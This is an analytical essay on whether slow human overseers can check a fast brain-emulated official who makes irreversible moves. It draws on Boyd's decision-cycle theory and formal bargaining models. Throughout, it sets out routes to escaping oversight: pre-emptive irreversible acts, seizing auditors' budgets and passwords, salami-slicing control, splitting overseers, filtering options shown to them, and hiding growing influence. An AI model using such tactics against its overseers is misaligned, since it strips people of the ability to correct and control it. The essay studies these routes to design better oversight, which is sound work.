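# Faits accomplis by fast emulated officials: can slow human oversight respond in time?

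## The problem and its basic terms

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, and it thinks as that person would. Nobody has yet made one of a human. If somebody did, it might run much faster than a living brain, and an emulated public official could do months of thinking in a day. The people supervising the official would still need time off and time to meet. The problem is whether they could respond in time if the official set out to do something irreversible.

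Suppose a government puts an emulated official in charge of a public investment fund and runs the emulation at 120 times the speed of a living brain. At six o'clock on a Friday evening, the official commits the fund to a set of long contracts. The oversight committee meets at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later. By then the official has had 315 days of subjective time to work out what the committee will object to and to prepare the next move. The committee would be in the same position even if the official were no cleverer than its members and sincerely believed in the contracts.

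### What a brain emulation is, and how far off

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means that works, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make up something plausible. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. The distinction matters for public office because a government that appointed an emulation would be relying on a known person's judgment in unforeseen situations, where an imitation is likely to fail.

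To make an emulation, researchers would have to record how living neurons behave, map how they connect, and run a model that fits both sets of data. Mapping currently means preserving a dead brain, cutting it into slices tens of nanometers thick, and imaging every slice. Complete maps exist only for small animals, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 in its brain. A human brain has about 86 billion. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses, the connections between neurons, is about one cubic millimeter. Experts had fully checked only 104 of the neurons in its first data release.

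The most recent assessment is a 2026 review by Ruohan Zhang and colleagues in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering*. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, which summarizes the review, mapping every synapse in a human brain is far beyond present technical and economic means. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the number of simulated neurons is a poor measure of progress. A copy of a particular person is limited by how much of that person's brain can be measured and how well the copy keeps up as the brain changes.

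Recent work supports them. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the scale of a whole human brain, on a Chinese supercomputer. But the model was derived from magnetic resonance imaging, which cannot show individual synapses, and the program generates connections by rule as it needs them. The model does not contain any particular person's memories. Stanford researchers plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about whether this is feasible or useful.

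People disagree about what counts as an emulation of even a fruit fly's brain. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fly, but the company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress". Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, responded by asking for agreed definitions and tests of success. A government would need such tests before it gave an emulation any power.

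### Why an emulation might run fast

Biology sets the speed of a living brain, whose neurons take about a millisecond to fire. A simulated brain can run faster on faster hardware because the same calculations finish sooner, so it gets through more of its own time in each calendar day. This already happens on a small scale. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes a model of a small cortical circuit that ran on four processors at 22.7 times the speed of living tissue.

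Large brain models have run slower than real time. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons that ran between 65 and 119 times slower, and a model of the human cerebellum that ran 578 times slower. Going from 65 times slower than real time to 120 times faster would require a 7,800-fold gain in speed, and a faithful emulation would probably need much more detailed neurons than these.

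Communication between machines is a further obstacle. Many brain models advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so at 120 times real time the computer has about 0.8 microseconds to finish each step. On the supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop across the network. Most signals in their model take many steps to arrive, which leaves some slack, but the fastest connections allow only one step. A human emulation at that speed would therefore need different hardware or a model that works with longer steps, neither of which is impossible. People assume speedups of 120 or 1,000 to explore what would follow, but no engineering result yet supports them for a human brain.

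### Why anyone would give an emulation authority

The case for relying on emulated people comes mostly from debates about advanced AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon warns that in an arms race toward artificial general intelligence, developers may neglect safety for fear of their rivals. The leading developer might be four years ahead, as Salamon says the United States was with the atomic bomb, and get emulation first. If its emulated researchers run a thousand times faster than living ones, the four-year lead gives them four thousand years to design safety measures.

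Other AI systems are fast too, so the argument for emulations depends on people already knowing roughly what humans are like, as well as on speed. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) presents emulation as a possible route to software that shares human aims simply because it derives from a human brain. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* adds that long experience with human minds might make emulations easier to understand than other AI, and so easier to correct.

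These proposals mainly concern research, and none describes a ministry run by an emulated minister. But a team that does a thousand years of work in a year also makes decisions at that rate. No supervisor working at ordinary human speed could approve each one, so anyone who wants the full benefit of the team's speed has to give it some authority to decide.

Many of the same people see the danger. Salamon warned that the copies of a single upload could take over, economically or by hacking. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* records a similar fear about one emulated bad actor. 80,000 Hours points out that humans can be selfish and cruel, and that human motives might not survive in an alien digital environment. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an uploaded human as disconnected from the rest of humanity and very powerful through fast, self-modified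 thought.

Human motives are at best a reason to trust an emulated official about as much as a human one, and governments still audit, overrule and dismiss human officials. If an emulation works too fast for those checks to happen in time, its human motives offer limited reassurance.

Economists and political scientists call the parties to this relationship the principal and the agent. The principal delegates power to the agent, who usually knows more about what is happening and may want something different. In the fund example, the principal is the committee, along with the legislature and courts behind it. Every remedy these overseers have depends on their learning about an act and responding while the response still matters. A speedup widens the usual gap in knowledge, because by Monday the official has spent ten months on a matter that the committee is hearing about for the first time.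 It also strains loyal officials. One who asks for guidance on Monday and gets it on Tuesday has waited four months by the official's own clock, and may well conclude that it is sensible to stop asking.

### Speedup and reply lag

The speedup, written *s*, is the number of days the official experiences per calendar day. Subjective time is time as the official experiences it, so

subjective time = *s* × calendar time.

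The reply lag is the calendar time from the official's act, or report, until the overseers' answer takes effect, which can be much later than when somebody notices. If the committee objects on Monday but a court order freezes the contracts only on Thursday evening, the reply lag is six days, and at *s* = 120 the official has had nearly two years.

The table gives the subjective time that passes during three reply lags.

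| Speedup (*s*) | Reply in one hour | Reply in one day | Reply in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 hours | 30 days | 7 months |
| 120 | 5 days | 4 months | 2.3 years |
| 365 | 15 days | 1 year | 7 years |
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 2.7 years | 19 years |

Because reply lag and speedup multiply, halving the lag helps overseers as much as halving the speedup. But they can cut the lag only so far. An hour is very fast for a committee, and at *s* = 1,000 the official still experiences six weeks in that time.

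The table overstates what the official can get done, though, because subjective time is only time to think, read and draft. Much of what a government does depends on banks, printers, soldiers and other living people, who work no faster than before. The time their parts of a plan take is the plan's acting time. For example, if a bank settles payments on Monday morning, the official has to wait until then, however long the wait is in subjective time.

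### What makes an act a fait accompli

A fait accompli, French for "accomplished fact", is a change that one side makes without the other's consent, leaving the other to accept it or take on the burden of undoing it. The political scientist Dan Altman, who studies how states take territory from one another, explains the idea with a wallet. A robber can use brute force, overpowering the owner and taking the wallet, or coercion, which needs the victim's cooperation, by threatening the owner until the owner hands it over. A thief who snatches the wallet and walks off uses neither of these methods and instead presents the owner with a fait accompli. The owner could still give chase, but the thief is betting that the owner will decide the wallet isn't worth a fight.

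The snatched wallet is an example of acceptance, in which overseers could undo the act but decide that doing so is not worth it. The fund's contracts might also be accepted if they carried large cancellation penalties. Acceptance does not depend much on speed, since it can succeed even when overseers learn of the act at once. A fast official's main advantage would be having more time to find an act just burdensome enough to reverse that overseers would let it stand.

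A fait accompli can also succeed by pre-emption, when the official finishes something irreversible before anyone can respond. An official might publish a secret, destroy an archive, or pay out money to people who spend it the same day. The overseers' resolve makes no difference, because they hear of the act too late to stop or undo it. Pre-emption works when the act takes less time than the reply lag, so a speedup has its most direct effect here, at least where the official spends most of the time planning rather than acting.

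A transfer of power weakens the overseers' ability to respond to it or to later acts. For example, an official might replace the committee's members, take over the auditors' budget, or change who holds the passwords to the payment system. These changes may be formally reversible, but the people who would reverse them have lost the means to do so, and they can respond less effectively to each later act. A transfer of power need not be fast, but a fast official could complete several steps of one between two meetings.

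Military writers have mostly studied acceptance, or why states put up with small losses. In the typical case in Altman's counts of land seizures, a state takes a small piece of territory and gambles that the owner will not go to war over it. The worry about fast officials mostly concerns pre-emption and transfer of power, so these findings apply to them only in part. John Boyd's decision cycle, the repeated sequence of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, is a military theory of speed, but its subject is how to beat an opponent, and overseers are supposed to be the official's superiors.

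### What kind of evidence exists

Nobody has observed an emulated official, so all the evidence is indirect. Formal models of bargaining and delegation can show when a completed act is hard to reverse, given their assumptions. Experiments and war games show what happens when people have more or less time to think than their opponents, though the differences in thinking time are far smaller than a factor of 120. Territorial seizures show how often real governments let a fait accompli stand.

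Perhaps the closest human parallel is officials on distant frontiers when a letter home took weeks or months. They held delegated power and could act many times before an answer came, but they thought no faster than the ministers they served. Courts that review an act only after it is complete face the same problem as the overseers of fast emulated officials, even though no one involved is sped up. Automated systems already act faster than their human supervisors can follow, but they do not hold office or have careers, causes or grudges.

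## Boyd's theory of decision speed and its critics

John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who later advised the Pentagon, developed the best-known theory of why the side that decides faster tends to win. His decision cycle is known as the OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide and act. According to the theory, the slower side falls further behind with every exchange, because its late decisions cause mistakes that slow it down even more. If that also happens between an emulated official and a committee, the committee's responses will become later and more error-prone with each exchange.

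### From fighter aircraft to "Patterns of Conflict"

The usual story begins in the Korean War, where American pilots in F-86 fighters did much better than pilots flying the Soviet-built MiG-15. Beakley, in *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop*, attributes this to the F-86's bubble canopy, which let the pilot spot an attacker sooner, and its faster roll. The pilot could turn toward the MiG, then reverse, and leave it pointing the wrong way.

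In a handwritten note reproduced in Brown's *Opportunity Lost* (2021), Boyd himself instead traced the loop to flight tests of two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and YF-17, in the early 1970s. He still used the Korean case as an example. His slides, as presented in Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2017), list it with the prototype tests, Israel's 1976 hostage rescue at Entebbe and Germany's defeat of France in 1940. He concluded from all of them that "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives."

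Boyd's hours-long briefing "Patterns of Conflict" extended the idea from aircraft to armies. He gave it from the late 1970s onward and kept revising it. He never wrote a book, and he left most of the explanation unwritten. The Marine Corps archive holds 33 versions of the slides for this briefing alone, so people who disagree about what Boyd meant can often each find a slide that supports their reading.

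### The four steps

Observing means taking in information, which for an oversight committee mostly means reading reports. Orienting means working out what the information implies. Boyd thought people do this through their inherited traits, culture and past experience, and by analyzing new information. Deciding means choosing a response, which Boyd treated as a hypothesis about what will work. Acting tests the hypothesis, and the result becomes something new to observe.

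Boyd's own diagram of the loop, which he did not draw until 1995, has many more connections than the popular version, a circle in which each step waits for the one before. In *Looped back in* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), the Air Force officer Dave Lyle explains that the steps run at the same time and feed back into one another, so nobody has to finish one cycle before starting the next. Orientation affects all the other steps. It guides observation, since an auditor who suspects fraud will ask for different documents from one who suspects bad luck. It can also lead to action without a deliberate decision, as when a trained pilot reacts to a glimpse of another plane.

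### How the slower side falls behind

Boyd advised commanders to "operate inside" an opponent's loop but never defined the phrase. Richards (2020) notes in *Boyd's OODA Loop* that Boyd came closest when he recommended acting "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity". The aim is to change the situation faster than the opponent can understand it.

Suppose the faster side acts and changes the situation while the slower side is still working out what it has observed. The slower side's decision then fits circumstances that no longer exist, so it achieves little or does harm. The slower side now has to make sense of its failed action as well as its opponent's newer moves. It has to start again if it realizes that its picture was out of date, and otherwise it bases its next decision on the mistake.

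Boyd expected people to lose confidence in one another as this went on. A 1987 briefing lists the effects he wanted to produce, starting with uncertainty and doubt and ending with panic and chaos. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, argues that Boyd chose the order deliberately and that each condition tends to bring on the next. Even mild doubt slows a group down, which gives the other side time for another move. Eventually the group may largely stop making decisions because they no longer seem to have any effect.

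Boyd's followers see the same thing in business. Richards and Rivera, in *The OODA Loop and Lean*, cite Yamaha's 1981 announcement that it would overtake Honda as the world's largest motorcycle maker. Over the next eighteen months Honda introduced 113 new models to Yamaha's 37, and Yamaha gave up. The result fits the theory, but it doesn't show that confusion was the cause. Honda was the larger company, and it may have won because buyers liked having more new models to choose from.

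### Three late orders

The investment fund from the earlier example shows how the mechanism might work against overseers. The official runs at *s* = 120. Suppose the committee needs two working days to turn a report into an order that binds the fund and its banks. The official's moves also depend on banks and trading partners, so the official completes only about one a day.

On Monday morning the committee learns that the official has been signing long-term contracts and orders the signing to stop. On Tuesday the official arranges a bank loan with the contracts as security. The official has signed the last contract by the time the order takes effect on Wednesday, so the official obeys it but nothing changes.

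On Wednesday the committee reads about the loan and forbids the official to draw on it. The order takes effect on Friday, but the official draws the money on Wednesday afternoon and moves it to a subsidiary on Thursday.

On Friday the committee tries to reverse everything by ordering the fund to cancel the contracts and repay the bank with the money in the subsidiary's account. The order is based on a report that was accurate when the committee read it, and it would have worked on Friday. But it takes effect on Tuesday, and by then the subsidiary has spent the money on equipment that it can't return. The fund has now cancelled its contracts and has no cash to repay the bank, so the third order has done more damage than the first two.

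A fast living official could have made the same moves, since each took at least a few hours of business time. The speedup matters because the emulated official had eight months of subjective time between the first report and the first order, and another eight months before the second. That is enough time to predict what the committee will probably do and choose a next step that will keep its order from working as intended. The members may start to blame the auditors or one another. Some will want to wait for complete information before issuing a fourth order, and the official can keep acting while they wait.

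### The case against Boyd

Boyd took much of his evidence from military history, especially German campaigns in the Second World War. In *The Blind Strategist* (2021), which Brown reviews, Stephen Robinson argues that Boyd relied on dishonest sources. German generals had written self-serving memoirs after the war, and the British theorist Basil Liddell Hart had tried to claim credit for their methods. In 1979 and 1980 Boyd and his allies questioned two of the generals in person, and the answers contradicted many of the group's assumptions. Robinson accuses Boyd of ignoring those answers and misleading later audiences.

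Brown, a Marine officer and author of a book on Boyd, found a serious flaw in Robinson's argument. Robinson judged Boyd's reaction to the meetings from a 1978 version of the briefing, which predates them. Boyd revised his slides for years afterward, and in a recording from about 1986 he called Liddell Hart's book "a lot of garbage". The charge of deliberate deceit therefore lacks support. But Brown doesn't show that Boyd corrected the German material, and he accepts that the meetings raise valid questions about the theory. Greenwood and Hoffman, in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, admire Boyd but grant that the most balanced observers see some bias in his choice of cases. Readers can learn from a list of chosen victories how speed might win a war, but not how often the faster side loses.

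Jim Storr, a British officer, denies that armies decide in loops. In a passage that Richards quotes, he says an army division apparently takes 24 hours to carry out an operation and at least 12 to plan it, so one loop should take 36 hours or more. Divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr concludes that they observe, orient and act continuously and decide only occasionally, so there is no cycle for an enemy to get inside.

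Storr also doubts the theory's account of air combat. A reader replying to Beakley quotes Storr as saying that the biographies of ace pilots "show almost no trace of iterative behaviour in combat". Beakley answers that the steps happen almost at once because pilots have done most of the orienting in advance, through years of training. That may be true, but if the steps can happen too fast to see, it is hard to know what evidence would count against the loop.

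Storr's objection applies less to committees than to armies. Many committees receive papers, meet, vote and then wait for the next meeting, so they are closer to the simple circle than a division is. Overseers who had someone with the power to act watching the official all day would be more like Storr's divisions and would reply sooner.

Other critics point to cases where speed failed. In *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat*, Luft (2023) argues that speed could not make up for the rigidity of the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's scheme for defeating France quickly at the start of the First World War. He also cites General Douglas MacArthur's rush into North Korea in 1950, which drew China into the war and led to several defeats.

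Sometimes the slower side wins by waiting. Price gives the example of insurgents who operate at a slow tempo and outlast a stronger enemy. Richards cites a 1995 paper on car design which found that delaying decisions can produce better cars sooner, since a company that decides carefully doesn't have to revisit its choices. These cases should encourage overseers up to a point, because waiting works for a side that can absorb its losses in the meantime. An insurgency can do that if it survives, and a carmaker can if its rivals don't take the whole market, but waiting doesn't help a committee whose official is about to destroy an archive.

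### Relative tempo and better orientation

Boyd's defenders reply that the critics are attacking the simple circle, which he never drew. They say he cared about tempo relative to the opponent's, and even more about orientation. Luft quotes NATO's similar definition of tempo as "the rate of military action relative to the enemy". A commander can improve relative tempo by slowing the enemy down, or by pausing and then striking unexpectedly. Boyd borrowed from Sun Tzu the idea of holding an opponent's attention with an expected move before making an unexpected one.

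Boyd's notes partly support his defenders. In 1988 he defined agility as the ability to change from one orientation to another. According to Richards and Rivera, he wrote in the margin of a book about car manufacturing that Japanese firms were inside Detroit's loop because they understood the Americans, who didn't understand them. If agility means changing orientation, the Schlieffen Plan supports Boyd, because the German army moved fast on a plan that it could not easily revise.

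But Richards goes too far in claiming that Boyd never promised a decisive advantage from a faster loop. In one of his slides, Boyd advises that to win, "we should operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries". He seems to have believed in both speed and understanding, and to have shifted his emphasis over the years. The broader theory is also harder to test. If speed, delay, surprise and insight can each explain a victory, almost any victory will fit the theory. Experiments and war games that vary thinking time directly are a better test of how much speed matters.

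The defenders' version is awkward for overseers because an emulated official can be both careful and fast. Living people usually have to trade orientation for speed, since a commander who must decide within an hour has little time to understand the problem. At *s* = 120, an emulated official gets five days of thought in that hour, so the critics' warnings about haste apply much less to it.

However, more time to think doesn't bring new information. Reports from the outside world still arrive at the usual pace, and Boyd believed that people who become closed off from the world lose touch with it. An official who thinks for four months between one morning's news and the next has to work with old facts for most of that time. The official might produce an excellent plan, but might also become very confident in a view that was wrong from the start.

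### "Decision advantage" in current military writing

Officers now discuss much of this under the names "decision advantage" and "decision dominance". Breaking Defense (2021) reported that the US Army's working definition of decision dominance was a commander's ability to "sense, understand, decide, act, and assess faster and more effectively than any adversary". The AI strategy that the US Department of War (2026) issued in January puts more weight on speed. In it, the Secretary of War declares that "speed wins" and tells the department to treat cycle time as a decisive variable. He also instructs leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

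Much of the other writing from 2026 is more cautious. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, point out that a decision based on a single snapshot may be out of date by the time it is carried out, while a slower decision may come too late. The fund's committee faces this choice. Murray et al. conclude that decision-makers need both speed and an understanding that keeps up with events. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, similarly expects the advantage to go to people and machines that can turn data into understanding, and expects sheer processing capacity to matter less.

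White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, worries that AI is removing the loop altogether. A system that predicts an enemy's move with enough confidence can act at once, without a human decision. White calls this "predict-act" and says it loses the feedback that made Boyd's loop adaptable. Since commanders can't step in at that speed, he wants them to set the conditions for action beforehand and to make restraint the default when a system is uncertain. A committee that can't review an official's decisions one by one would have to set similar conditions and defaults in advance.

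Speed also affects what the slower side gets to see. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes targeting software that shows a commander one recommended target and filters out the alternatives. The commander still approves the target, but the real choice happened earlier, during the filtering. An emulated official who prepares a committee's papers could have the same effect without lying, by spending subjective weeks deciding which options to include. Talbert proposes deliberately slowing the process where consequences are irreversible, and requiring systems to show competing options even when this takes longer.

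Demanding more reports from the official could backfire. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* cites work by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis, who find that more information improves decisions only up to a point and then makes them worse. A fast official could pass that point within hours. Overseers who trust the official's summaries instead might also lose the ability to judge for themselves. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, make this argument about commanders who rely on AI, because their intuition develops through practice.

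### Overseers are not an enemy army

Overseers can order an official to stop, which a general cannot do to an enemy. The fund's committee made the mistake of answering each move separately. On Monday it could have suspended the official's power to sign anything. The suspension would have taken effect on Wednesday whatever the official had done in the meantime, and it would have prevented the loan from being drawn and everything that followed.

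This advantage has limits. A suspension does not recover money already spent. It also depends on banks and staff knowing who holds authority, so an official who has already carried out a transfer of power may be able to ignore it. The two sides are then opponents, and Boyd's theory applies more directly.

Until then, the official has good reasons not to confuse the overseers. A public official needs other people to honor signatures and approve budgets, and an emulated one also needs somebody to keep the computers running. Richards warns that Boyd's methods can backfire in contests where other people pick the winner, as voters do in politics. A confused committee might become passive, as Boyd would predict, but it might also call in the legislature and the courts, much as MacArthur's advance brought in China. An official who planned to stay in office would usually want the committee to feel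 well informed, unless the official expected a single act to make the committee's cooperation unnecessary.

Boyd also had a theory of how people on the same side should work together, which may suit overseers better than his advice on defeating enemies. He thought subordinates could act quickly without explicit orders as long as they shared an outlook with their superiors. To build that outlook, he wanted leaders and subordinates to interact continuously with each other and with the outside world. A large speedup makes this hard. If the committee and the official meet every week, then at *s* = 120 the official experiences 2.3 years between meetings. Their outlooks could easily diverge in that time, even if they began the same, and the committee would have had only a week to notice.

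## Why a completed act is hard to undo: the formal models

Suspending the fund's official would prevent the next contract, but the fund would still be bound by the contracts already signed. Once an act is complete, the risk shifts from whoever wanted the change to whoever wants it reversed. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on how states expand in small steps, quotes Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, "The former defender is now the potential challenger". The committee only had to say no on Friday, but by Monday it has to go to court or pay penalties, and money already spent or fear of losing face may make it more willing to give in.

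Political scientists have built mathematical models of why a completed act is hard to undo. The models leave out most of what goes on in a government, but they show which assumptions lead to that result, and so where an official's speed would matter.

### Seizing instead of asking

It isn't obvious why anyone would seize something when seizure can start a fight and negotiation might gain much of it peacefully. Ahmer Tarar modeled this choice in a 2016 article, "A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli". *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Hastey 2020) describes the model as a dispute between two states over something they can divide, such as land. Only one state is dissatisfied with the present division, and it can open negotiations or seize part of the land at once. Tarar holds the balance of power fixed, so neither state acts because it is growing stronger or weaker.

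The dissatisfied state may seize because the defender doubts that a seizure is feasible and so offers too little in advance. A defender who knew it was feasible would have a reason to offer more. The dissatisfied state can't remove this doubt by talking, since a state that was bluffing would say the same thing.

The challenger may also seize because negotiating would give the defender time to prepare. The defender could promise not to prepare, but would gain by breaking the promise. Van Jackson summarizes Tarar's argument as a commitment problem of this kind in a 2016 War on the Rocks article.

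Both reasons could apply to an emulated official, even a well-meaning one. A committee that has never seen anyone reorganize a whole fund in an afternoon may not believe it can happen, so it may never make a rule against it. An official who asks permission gives the committee a chance to change the passwords first. The wait for an answer would also feel long to the official, which is another reason not to ask.

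The comparison is imperfect because Tarar's states have no superior who could dismiss them, so an official who wants to keep the job has more to lose by seizing. The committee can also reduce its doubts by testing what the official can do before handing over any power.

### How small losses add up

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, considers disputes over something that is itself a source of strength. His main example is territory, which a state can use to raise armies. In each round, one state imposes a new division of the territory, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. Both lose something by fighting, and the winner takes all the territory. Each side's chance of winning depends on what it held before the new division, because the first state hasn't had time to exploit the land it gained. If the other state accepts, the first starts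 the next round stronger.

Although each concession makes the defender's next refusal weaker, Fearon proves that the defender won't fight immediately if the land is finely divisible and small gains bring only small increases in strength. The grabber can then always find a slice too small to be worth a war.

Suppose an official and a group of overseers share control of a government's money. Controlling all of it for one round is worth 1, and each round is worth half as much as the one before, so controlling all of it forever is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. A showdown reduces the overseers' payoff by 0.4, and each side's chance of winning equals the share of the money it controls.

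The overseers and the official start with half each. If the overseers fight, they have an even chance of winning 2, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.6. If they instead let the official take 60 percent, they keep 0.4 this round. Fighting next round, with a 40 percent chance of winning, would be worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.4, or 0.2 when valued today. Accepting is therefore also worth 0.6, so they have no reason to fight. If the official had taken 70 percent at once, accepting would have been worth only 0.4, and they would have fought.

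| Official's share before the grab | Largest share the overseers will accept | Value to them of fighting | Value to them of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 70% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Fearon's formula for the size of each slice is *c*(1 − δ)², where *c* is the defender's cost of fighting and δ is the value of the next round relative to this one. Here each slice is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 percentage points. Slices of that size would raise the official's share from 50 percent to 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. But at 80 percent the overseers already do no better by fighting than by giving up, so the official can take the rest at once. Accepting a slice was never a mistake, because fighting would have been no better, but each acceptance left the overseers with less to fight for.

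Fearon compares this with a dispute over something that does not affect power. Suppose the overseers' chance of winning stayed at 50 percent whatever the official controlled. The official could then take 20 points in the first round, twice as much as before, but nothing after that. When control brings power, overseers resist more stubbornly but still eventually lose everything. They would be safer if the official had no authority over anything they needed to resist with, such as the auditors' budget.

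The result also depends on the official having the initiative. In this example, whichever side makes the take-it-or-leave-it moves can gradually absorb the other, so overseers who moved first could win back control the same way. The result also depends on how sensitive the chance of winning is to what each side holds. When small gains change the odds a lot, the side that starts well ahead tends to take over, which should reassure overseers who begin with most of the power. When gains change the odds little, the two sides tend to settle near an equal split. That split is stable, but it would be a poor result for a legislature that meant only to lend its power.

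### Where speed changes Fearon's result

Making grabs more often helps a fast official only a little. Suppose the rounds in the example become half as long, while the overseers' patience in calendar time and what they lose by fighting stay the same. The overseers have less time to enjoy what they keep before the next grab, so they will tolerate losing only just under 6 points per grab. The official gains about 12 points in the time it used to take to gain 10. However short the rounds become, the gain over that same time stays below 14.

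The reply lag matters far more. Fearon assumes the defender can hit back before the grabber has used the new territory. Overseers who reply on Monday may face an official who spent the weekend using Friday's gains to remove their access to the accounts. If the odds depend on what each side holds after the grab, the official in the example can take everything in one move. The overseers would then have no chance of winning, and a showdown would only leave them another 0.4 worse off.

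That conclusion holds only if the official can finish the grab and turn it into power before overseers can respond, and both steps take time to carry out. Getting a new head of audit appointed would probably take too long, but where software alone controls access, both steps might take minutes.

Fearon also identifies conditions under which the defender fights instead of giving way. The stakes may not divide finely enough, or a small gain may bring a sudden jump in strength, as he suggests might happen with strategic territory such as the Golan Heights. In the second case, the defender may prefer a war now to extortion later. A binding promise not to exploit the new position could avoid the war, but the grabber has no way to make one. Sole control of a government's payment system might bring a similar jump in strength. Overseers who saw an official reaching for it would have good reason to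 force a confrontation first, even if the step looked small.

Hastey combines the two models by letting power shift over time and letting the rising state seize territory without going to war. This makes preventive war more likely, because the declining state expects to lose territory to later seizures and so has less to gain from continuing to bargain. An emulated official who learns more about the government every subjective year is a rising power in this sense. Overseers might sensibly dismiss such an official on weaker evidence than they would need against a human one, and an official who foresaw that would have a reason to hide any growing influence.

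### Overseers who notice at once and still fail

Tarar and Fearon treat the defender as a single decision-maker, but overseers are committees, legislatures and courts whose members want different things. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989) show that disagreement alone can stop a legislature from undoing what an agency has done, even in a model where legislators notice the agency's act immediately and passing a new law takes no effort.

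In the model, three legislators, called 1, 2 and C, choose a policy on air pollution. Policies differ in how strict they are and in how much they favor existing factories over new ones. Each legislator has an ideal policy and dislikes any other in proportion to its distance from that ideal. Only C, acting as a one-person committee, can propose a change. The legislature then votes between C's proposal and the status quo, with no amendments, and two votes win. Everybody knows what everybody else wants.

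McCubbins and colleagues present the example as a diagram. The table below uses invented distances that produce the same sequence of events. Each number is the distance between a policy and a legislator's ideal policy, so lower is better for that legislator.

| Legislator | Q0, the old policy | B0, the bargain | Q1, what the agency does | B1, the best correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 16.3 |
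| 2 | 8 | 12.2 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 14 | 2 | 6.6 | 3 |

The legislature starts at Q0. C needs one more vote and wants to concede as little as possible to get it. Legislator 1 is unhappy with Q0 and will support any improvement, so C proposes B0, adjusted slightly in 1's favor. It passes with the votes of C and 1.

The agency then puts Q1 into effect. C finds out the same day and would like to restore B0, but B0 would now lose. Legislator 2 never liked it, and legislator 1 is better off under Q1. C's best option is to make a deal with legislator 2 and pass B1, which leaves C a little worse off than under the original bargain. Legislator 1, C's partner in that bargain, briefly gains from the agency's disobedience but ends up worse off than under any of the other policies.

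The agency doesn't get to keep Q1 either, but it has destroyed the bargain it was supposed to carry out. Better monitoring would not have saved that bargain. The legislators have the same preferences as before, but the policy that stays in force if they do nothing has changed, and this changes what each of them will vote for.

The same thing could happen to the fund's committee. Suppose a contract the official signed on Friday evening pays for a factory in a member's home region. That member voted for the spending limits the official broke, and would never have proposed breaking them. But the member might not vote to cancel the factory, and then an emergency meeting on Friday night would have gone no better than Monday's. A living official could have chosen the same contract, but would have had less time to work out which one would split the committee.

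### When every overseer has a veto

McCubbins and colleagues also give a version in which the House, the Senate and the President must all agree to any new law. This version ignores veto overrides. The ideal policies of the three form the corners of a triangle, and the original bargain, B0, lies inside it. If the agency moves policy to another point inside the triangle, at least one of the three will prefer the new policy to B0 and will block a law restoring B0.

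If the agency goes outside the triangle, all three can gain from correcting it. Even then they probably won't get back to B0, because they have to bargain from the new status quo, which changes the set of deals that all of them will accept.

The size of the triangle depends on how much the overseers disagree. If they all wanted the same policy, the triangle would shrink to a point, and they could reverse any departure from that policy. An official who wanted more freedom could therefore try to widen the overseers' disagreements as well as exploit them.

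Vetoes can thus protect the official. A government might require several bodies to approve important decisions to prevent rash ones. But if the official can act without their approval, and they must all agree before anyone can undo the act, each additional veto makes the act harder to reverse. The remedy is to let at least one overseer reverse an act alone. McCubbins and colleagues point out that the President is partly in this position, because the President can dismiss the heads of executive agencies and issue orders without Congress. They therefore expect Congress to care more about controlling agencies in advance.

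### A clean-air rule that Congress could not undo

Their real-world case is the Clean Air Act, which Congress rewrote in 1970. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at first read the law as letting air in clean regions get dirtier, as long as it met national standards. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued. In 1972 a federal court ordered the agency to reject state plans that allowed this, and the next year an equally divided Supreme Court let the order stand. In 1974 the agency issued rules to prevent "significant deterioration" of clean air.

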